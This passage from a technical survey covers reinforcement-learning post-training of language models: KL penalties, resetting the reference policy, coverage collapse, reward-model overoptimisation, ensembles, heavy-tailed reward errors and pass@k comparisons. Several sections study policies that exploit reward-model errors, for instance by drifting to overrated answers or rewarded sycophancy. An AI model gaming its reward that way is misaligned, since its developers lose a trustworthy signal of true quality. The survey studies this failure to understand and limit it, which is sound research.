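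The kind of reward affects how likely this is. If every answer scores 0 or 1, the average reward on a prompt is the probability of an optimal answer. Gradient flow without a penalty never lowers the average reward, so with a single prompt it cannot lower coverage either. Collapse must then have another cause, such as updates for one prompt that disturb the answers to another, or noise from small samples. A reward model gives graded scores, so a policy can settle on an answer that scores nearly as well as the best one. The theorem is therefore more relevant to preference-based training than to training on answers that a program marks right or wrong.

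### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps a strong KL penalty but changes the reference policy from which it measures distance. After a number of gradient steps, the current policy replaces the starting model as the reference. Training then continues towards a new regularised optimum, which is again close to the current policy.

If each round found its regularised optimum exactly, the policy after t rounds would be

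probability ∝ starting probability × exp(t × reward / β)

and its suboptimality would be at most β × log(C) / t, where C describes the starting model. This update multiplies the odds of a better answer against a worse one in every round, however rare the better answer is. In the three-answer example with β = 1, A's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.062 in the first round and 0.072 in the second. A overtakes B after 28 rounds, and suboptimality falls below 0.01 after 50. The general bound would have allowed 300.

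Real training can only approximate each round's optimum, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that they do no serious harm if the KL divergence between each new policy and its target stays below

1 / (64 × C × T² × log(eT))

where T is the total number of rounds. Final suboptimality is then at most β × log(2C) / T, and for most prompts no policy along the way gives optimal answers less than half as often as the starting model did. With C = 6, β = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes 249 rounds, and "most prompts" means at least 80% of them. But each round has to finish within about 6 × 10^−9 of its target, which is an extremely demanding condition. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch.

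This part of the theory holds for any kind of policy. Huang and colleagues can show that an algorithm meets the condition only for softmax-linear policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the same features, as it was in the linear model of Zhu and colleagues. For a version of PPO with resets and without clipping, the number of gradient steps needed is then at most about

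C × B³ / ε³

up to logarithms, where B limits the size of the features and weights. The number of sampled answers also grows in proportion to the number of features.

An upper bound of this kind is polynomial where REINFORCE's lower bound is exponential, but the exponential bound is larger only when ε is very small. In the problem built for ε = 0.0001, the polynomial bound is about 2 × 10^13 steps, more than the minimum of 6 × 10^10 for REINFORCE. At ε = 0.00001, the figures are 2 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^34. For ordinary tolerances, the toy run is better evidence than these bounds. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut the time to reach 0.99 from 7,364 steps to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520.

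Some developers already use resets. The training recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL replace the reference policy periodically, and the recipes for Kimi K1.5 and K2 measure each update from the current policy. Other recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty and rely on clipping. Huang and colleagues find that clipping reduces the number of samples needed when some probabilities change a lot, but they leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

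They also warn that online DPO is prone to collapse because it keeps the starting model as its reference. This is plausible but unproven. Online DPO has the same optimum as penalised REINFORCE, but it minimises a different loss and so follows a different path. Kim and colleagues proved that online DPO converges fast, but they assumed that each round finds the best fit, so their proof doesn't rule out collapse.

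Kim and colleagues regarded the drift from a moving reference as a flaw. Huang and colleagues want this drift because they assume the reward is correct, which would make the highest-scoring answer the best one. With a learned reward model, resets reduce the loss from incomplete optimisation but may increase the loss from reward-model error.

### Prompts that the starting model cannot answer

Resets preserve the coverage that a starting model has. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how much reinforcement learning can achieve on prompts where the starting model has almost no coverage. In this setting, each prompt has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and only that answer earns a reward, which is 1. The model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features, and some choice of weights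 scores every correct token higher than the alternatives by at least a certain margin.

Their main algorithm is a variant of REINFORCE that draws half of its training answers from the starting model and half uniformly at random. It updates the weights only when an answer is correct, raising that answer's log-probability. This log-probability is a concave function of the weights, so it has none of the flat regions where ordinary policy gradient gets stuck.

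Suppose the sampling policy gives the correct answer to a prompt with probability at least α. The average error on such prompts falls to ε after about

1 / (α × margin² × ε)

steps, apart from logarithms and a factor for how common these prompts are. With α = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 and a target error of 5%, this comes to 200,000 steps, which is large but manageable.

The error over all prompts depends on the hardest ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) as the probability of a correct answer that the starting model exceeds on all but a share ε of prompts. If the model has at most a one-in-a-billion chance on 5% of prompts, then Q(0.05) is about one in a billion. An algorithm that can try several answers per prompt needs at most about

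(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / margin²

checks of an answer to bring the overall error down to ε. The first term can never exceed k^N, the cost of guessing at random, but that is no comfort for long answers.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better if it learns only whether complete answers are correct. This result is related to Foster and colleagues' lower bound on sampling time, but it limits how few reward checks an algorithm can use. Replacing the checker with a learned reward model wouldn't help, because the algorithm would have to query that model just as often.

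Avoiding this problem through more supervised training beforehand would take many labelled examples. With fewer than about 1/(margin² × ε), any training method may do no better than guessing on a share ε of prompts. With considerably more, ordinary supervised training already gets the error down to about ε, which leaves reinforcement learning little to improve. Both results are for the worst case, in which learning to answer some prompts doesn't help with others.

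In a synthetic experiment with 128-token answers and 32 possible tokens, the starting model had a chance below 10^−12 of answering correctly on 4 of 32 types of prompt. Reinforcement learning on complete answers left all four at about zero. This was almost certain to happen unless progress on the other prompts carried over. The run sampled about 4 million answers, but only some 500,000 were to those four types, and at the starting probability the chance that even one was correct was less than one in a million. The result is informative because it shows that progress did not carry over, even though the model used the same weights for all prompts. Whether it does in a large language model is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

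### Rewards for each step

Feedback on unfinished answers greatly reduces the work needed to find a correct answer. This feedback, called a process reward, lets the algorithm check after each token whether the answer is correct so far. The algorithm can then try tokens until one passes, keep it, and move on to the next position.

If the starting model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it produces a fully correct 128-token answer about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. Checking token by token finds the answer after about 256 tries on average. It makes even random guessing feasible, because the expected number of tries falls from k^N to about N × k, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the answer's length. With 32 possible tokens and a length of 128, the number falls from about 10^193 to 4,096.

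The bound from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu changes in the same way. The number of checks depends on the likelihood of the least likely correct token in an answer instead of the likelihood of the whole answer, and it grows only in proportion to the answer's length. In their synthetic experiment, training with process rewards raised the success rate on the four types of prompt where complete-answer rewards had failed.

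Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's process reward, however, identifies the single correct continuation at every token without error. Human comparisons of finished replies don't provide such a reward, and most questions have many good answers that begin differently. They leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently. A policy could exploit any errors in a learned process reward at every step.

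### When all answers score alike

The softmax gradient can also vanish because of its second factor, the difference between an answer's reward and the average. Since p² is never more than p, the squared length of the gradient is at most the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers, so the length is at most the reward's standard deviation. Razin, Zhou and co-workers extended this kind of bound to language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2024).

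Reward variance is low when the policy nearly always gives excellent answers or nearly always gives bad ones. If one in a million of its answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is only 0.001, even though the policy earns almost none of the possible reward. A small gradient therefore doesn't mean that training has nearly finished. Huang and colleagues group this slowdown with others that depend on the starting model's coverage and stay mild when that coverage is good.

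Variance also explains how a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly. Accuracy usually means the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, which does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Take the same three answers, with starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, and train on the true reward or on one of two reward models:

| Source of the scores | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial rate of rise in true reward |
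|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.038 |
| Compressed model | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.0004 |
| Model that swaps A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.043 |

The compressed model makes no ranking errors, but true reward rises about a hundred times more slowly with it than with the model that swaps A and B. At first, training with the inaccurate model even raises true reward faster than training with the true reward itself, because it moves probability more quickly from C to B. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves more generally that true reward can rise more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a less accurate one if the accurate model's rewards have too little variance.

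Developers could correct uniform compression by multiplying all the scores by a constant, but this doesn't work when the scores differ only for answers that the policy rarely gives. Variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. If the policy gave C only once in a thousand answers and B correspondingly more often, the variance of the true reward would fall from 0.13 to 0.0013, even though the reward itself hadn't changed. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one starting model and poorly for training another.

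Without a KL penalty, however, long training with the swapped scores leads to a policy that always gives B, with a permanent loss of 0.1. The compressed scores eventually lead to A. Which reward model produces the better policy therefore depends on when the developers stop training.

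## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Developers need to know the true reward to stop training at the right moment, but human ratings measure it only noisily. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human raters with a large reward model. They trained a smaller reward model on the large model's comparison labels, trained a policy against the smaller model, and then scored that policy with the large one. The large model's score is the true reward by definition, so overoptimisation can be measured as a fall in that score.

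The stand-in for the true reward was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The reward models under test had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The stand-in labelled 100,000 comparisons, always in favour of the answer it scored higher, without the randomness of Bradley-Terry raters. Gao and colleagues trained the reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the rest to check them. They then optimised against each reward model with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers and leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

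One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". With N between 100 and 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado. The reward model's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### The shape of the curve

Single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N this divergence has an exact formula:

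KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation uses u, the share of all possible answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N picks that answer only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so it multiplies the answer's probability by N × u^(N−1). If ties are rare, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the formula above. The KL divergence is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only 10.0 for N = 60,000.

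With the starting model's average true reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β − β log d.

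| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the best-of-N peak, but it is the distance.)

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is a fair test. Their curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the initial policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

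They suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the true reward's variance. Selecting answers with high scores then raises the true reward by only 80% as much as the score, because the rest of the increase is noise. This lowers α but never makes the true reward fall. The fall, which β measures, probably comes from answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

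PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher reward, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

All these scores are relative to the starting model. They show where further training starts to lower the score, but not how far the peak is below the best policy's reward.

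### How far more comparisons raise the peak

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the peak, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and proposed one. Their stand-in had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. This peak closely followed

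a + b × √(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A formula with log M did almost as well at 99.0%, but √M managed only 80% and M itself 57%. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M as well.

To repeat the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons if the peak grows with log M, and 1.2 billion if it grows with √(log M). These are extrapolations far beyond the data. The search over N also stopped at a KL divergence of 8, so it would have missed any higher peak beyond that.

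Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple selection problem. Suppose that the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many draws lies only slightly further out than the best of a few: about 3.2σ above the mean for a thousand draws and 4.9σ for a million. They prove that no policy within a KL divergence of K from the starting model can gain more than

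σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. So K should grow roughly with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

This bound is much more pessimistic than the one from Zhu and colleagues, in which suboptimality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because it assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about any other answer. That assumption doesn't hold in the experiment, where all the test prompts were new and the reward models must have generalised from the answers they had seen. So although the formula describes the results well, the selection problem can't be the whole explanation.

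Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that training on the same comparisons repeatedly made little difference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The threshold may be specific to their setup, since the curve from Aouad and colleagues fits well from 600 comparisons up.

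### Larger and more accurate reward models

Larger reward models also raised the peak. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, but β fell steadily as size increased, so the peak was higher and came later.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the same benefit with a newer kind of reward model, a language model that picks the better of two answers. The stand-in for the true reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories, trained on Reddit votes. It labelled story pairs to train smaller judges, which then supplied the comparisons for online DPO. A 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter judge, so a reward model larger than the policy can help.

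However, a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict agreed with the stand-in more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched pairs. Their policies' peak ratings were 126 Elo points higher on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Further training also raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the stand-in from 79% to 82%, but the judge then produced a worse policy than it had before.

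In one experiment, training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its agreement with the stand-in for the true reward from 60% to 83%. A policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 of a policy that learned from the untrained judge.

Razin and co-workers predicted this pattern, although low reward variance is not an obvious explanation here, since the judges give verdicts instead of scores. Where a judge errs may matter more than how often. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A separate, larger judge compared a sample of the stories and preferred those from the verdict-only side in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

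### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same true reward whatever the weight. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the peak true reward. It did raise the reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the true reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

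If the penalty works like early stopping, a heavy penalty can also stop training too soon. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest true rating over the first 250 steps rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. None of those runs went far enough for the lighter penalty to do harm.

Choosing when to stop is harder without a stand-in for the true reward. The reward model's score keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so a developer has to collect fresh human judgements of the current policy to notice the decline. The rule that K should grow with log M doesn't give a usable number because p is unknown for real prompts.

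### Ensembles of reward models

A remedy that acts on the score itself might raise the peak. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a multiple of the variance between the scores

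The last two are practical approximations to pessimism, since an answer scores well only if the models' scores for it are high and roughly agree. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the stand-in for the true reward had 7 billion. Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a random 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-N, the two pessimistic scores removed overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, even with noisy labels. The final true reward was up to 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, because one badly wrong model can raise the average.

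PPO was harder to control. The pessimistic scores reduced the decline, but preventing it also took a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and a good deal of true reward was lost as a result. In this setting, combining an ensemble with a small penalty prevented the decline with less loss of true reward than using the penalty alone.

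Five reward models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons will share some of their mistakes. If all five overrate long answers, even the lowest of their scores for a long answer will be too high. Ensembles therefore protect best against errors that vary with the random seed.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. In place of the true reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset.

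As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With light penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted these results, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

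Song and colleagues had proved that DPO can shift probability to answers that no comparison covers, which is one possible cause of the decline. The experiment can't establish whether it was the cause, because people labelled the comparisons but GPT-4 judged the outcome. Some of the decline could come from GPT-4 disagreeing with the human raters.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers often retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict what this would achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with unchanged coefficients, and the gains add up, the total true reward is

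k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k compared with one long round. Two rounds add 0.69βd, a third adds another 0.41βd and a fourth another 0.29βd. Retraining does not change the loss from selecting random noise, which lowers α.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter stand-in for the true reward, and comparisons for 1,000 prompts per round. Most results are averages over eight runs. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the initial model. Gains shrank after the third round, consistent with the formula, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

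Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data, so the improvement could have come from fresh comparisons or just from having more of them. A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even without extra data.

Policies did much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting. Once a policy had overoptimised, later rounds often failed to correct it, even with a better reward model. In these runs the KL penalty measured distance from the latest policy, as in the resets that Huang and colleagues propose. Their proof assumed a correct reward. When the reward is learned, the drift that these resets allow can evidently harm the policy in ways that later rounds may not correct.

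### Heavy-tailed errors

The experiments so far cover typical errors, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers what happens if a few errors are enormous. It treats the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the share of answers with an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows.

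A policy can exploit such errors by copying the starting model nearly all the time and giving an answer with an error above t in a share 10/t of cases. This raises the average score by about 10 or more. The KL divergence it costs depends on how rare these answers were to begin with:

| Share of answers with an error above t | KL divergence, t = 1,000 | KL divergence, t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
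| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| exp(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as t grows, so no fixed penalty weight can prevent the exploit. At t = 1,000,000, the policy differs from the starting model in one answer out of 100,000. The policy therefore scores very well on the penalised objective, but its average true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed.

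The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and the KL divergence will probably both keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as the first RLHF work on language models did. Capping the reward model's score would rule out the exploit.

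To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely turns up extreme cases, they also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. Using the best example they found in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Current reward models therefore don't seem to have tails heavy enough to be dangerous, though a better search might find worse examples.

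Light tails alone do not make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward has no upper bound, true reward and the reward model's error both have light tails, and the two are independent. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true reward rises and then falls, so at least one of these conditions must fail in practice. Independence seems the most likely to fail, because the answers that a reward model overrates most tend to be bad in some particular way, such as being padded or off the subject.

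### How the stand-in differs from people

A stand-in is a model, and it is much more consistent than people are. Labels from the stand-in that Gao and colleagues used never contradicted each other, whereas Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human raters at 60% to 75%. Adding noise to the labels narrows this gap. Aouad and colleagues drew some of their labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 34% of them, and the peak still grew at about the same slow pace.

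Random reversals are the easy kind of error, though, because they average out, unlike mistakes that raters share, such as the liking for flattery behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this gap between what raters choose and what people want. Their stand-in for human raters had the same architecture as the reward models trained on its labels, which may have made it easier to imitate than a person.

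The stand-in for the true reward can also be wrong. For the riddle about the sponge, best-of-N with N = 30,000 picked an answer about potholes, which the stand-in scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". Raychev and colleagues found that when the rating of one of their verdict-only policies was at its peak, 94% of the stories sampled from it began with the same line. The judge that served as the true reward rated these stories highly, but a human reader would soon tire of them.

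## Experiments on answers the starting model rarely gives

When a policy in the last section fell short, the cause could have been errors in the reward model or an optimiser that missed the best answers. With verifiable rewards, the reward model is replaced by a program that checks each answer and usually scores it 1 or 0. If the policy still doesn't earn full reward on the training questions, the cause is the optimiser or the limits of the network.

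These experiments test whether a policy-gradient method can find a good answer that the starting model rarely gives and then make the model give it often. They involve no raters and seldom use graded scores, so they do not measure preference training itself.

### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly controlled the starting probability of the rewarded answer. The task was to produce one exact 14-word film quotation. An answer containing the quotation received a reward of 1, minus a deduction for extra text, and any other answer received 0. They left one version of each model unmodified. They raised the quotation's probability in a second version by supervised training on a mixture of examples, 20% of which were the quotation, and trained a third version to avoid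 it. All three versions then went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Raised, before | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation stayed at 0.00% throughout. Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so 0.00% means the true probability was very likely below 0.03%.

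The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but their table lists its result as 10%, about twenty times its starting figure. These two models also differ in size and family, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting probability. The two versions of Qwen3-1.7B make a better comparison, because the same network reached 98.7% when it started from 14%. Qwen3-8B never found the quotation without the extra examples, even though it was the largest model.

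The plateau occurs because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt, so a group in which every answer scores 0 provides no training signal. With eight answers per group, about a quarter of groups would contain the quotation at a starting probability of 3.52%, but only one in 26 would at 0.48%. Each success makes the next one more likely, so progress is slow at first and then very fast.

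No single starting probability separates success from failure, though. Clay and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME 2025, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The model's initial probability of answering correctly was 3.9%, slightly better than Qwen2-7B had with the quotation, yet training with right-or-wrong rewards raised it only to 10.2%. When they first raised the starting probability to 26.6%, training brought it to 85.9%. Each figure is based on 128 samples, so the rise from 3.9% to 10.2% is from about 5 correct answers to 13.

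### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues also tried rewarding close answers. For the quotation, they gave a higher reward when fewer single-character edits were needed to turn the model's output into the target. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0% and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. Partial credit also weakens the incentive to get the quotation exactly right, because an almost perfect one earns almost the full reward. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised starting probability did worse with this reward than with the strict one.

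For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five intermediate steps. Later steps earned more reward, to keep the policy from learning only the easy ones, and solutions that repeated themselves without making progress lost 0.3. Training with this reward raised the unmodified model's success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that the barrier comes from all-or-nothing rewards and that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour with almost no starting probability. The first conclusion agrees with the theory of process rewards, but their evidence for the second is weaker. A model that solves a problem once in 26 attempts already has a meaningful chance of solving it, and where the starting probability really was close to zero, training failed even with partial credit. They also wrote the five steps for a single problem whose solution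 they knew, which nobody can do for every prompt in a training set.

The version trained to avoid the correct AIME answer, 117, shows how partial credit can leave a policy short of the optimum. It never gave that answer, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the maximum for any wrong answer and the fixed reward for answering 118, which counts one solution twice. A reward model's graded scores could similarly help a policy move towards a rare good answer, but the policy could get stuck in the same way.

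### Many attempts at each problem

For ordinary benchmarks, researchers can't set the starting probability, but they can estimate it by sampling many answers. They usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would contain no correct one. *The Flexibility Trap* gives the standard formula:

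pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers)

(*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) is a paper on language models that can fill in text in any order.)

Suppose a starting model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
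| 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model does three times as well as the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at seven attempts because it can still solve B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover on real benchmarks. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to versions trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. On tests ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024, the trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The paper reports the same pattern for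 programming and for questions about images. In one set of runs, pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell.

Training may still have succeeded at its own objective. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward is pass@1, and giving up a 2% chance on problem B lowers pass@1 very little. But the result shows how much reward was available, since a policy that always gave the correct answers found in 256 attempts would have a pass@1 equal to the starting model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues measured the gap between that figure and the trained model's pass@1 for six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. The gap was large for all six and differed little between them, so the trained policies were well short of optimal even with a correct reward.

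Part of this gap is a failure to generalise, because the test questions were not in the training data. Pass@k is also a poor measure of how easily training could close the gap. *The Flexibility Trap* treats a high pass@k as a sign that reinforcement learning can learn the answer. At a starting probability of 3.9%, pass@128 is above 99%, yet ordinary training failed on the AIME problem that Clay and colleagues used. Yue and colleagues point out that at a very large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so only values of k that are practical to sample are informative.

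### Lucky guesses

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that such guesses inflate the starting models' scores at large k. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct too. By this measure, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with the DAPO recipe, a variant of GRPO, stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024.

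An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. It may have made mistakes, and it may have approved the trained model's solutions more readily because they were tidier. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports manual checks, in which most correct answers had valid reasoning behind them, especially at larger k.

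Lucky guesses may well explain the crossover on AIME, where answers are short and the hand-checked sample is tiny. They can't easily explain it in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

### Losses on the training questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, removed the problem of generalisation by measuring results on the training questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, drawing 16 answers per question in each pass through the data, and counted how many questions each model had solved at least once so far. They then drew the same number of answers from the untrained models. The models being trained were ahead at first, but by the end they had solved fewer questions than the untrained models.

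Song, Kempe and Munos found that the variety of final answers shrank even on questions the model had never solved. These questions produce no reward and therefore no update, so if questions were independent of each other, the model would keep answering them exactly as the starting model does. Updates on the solved questions had evidently made the model repeat itself on the unsolved ones. The proof that gradient flow cannot lower coverage with 0-or-1 rewards covers only a single prompt, so it does not rule out damage from updates on other prompts.

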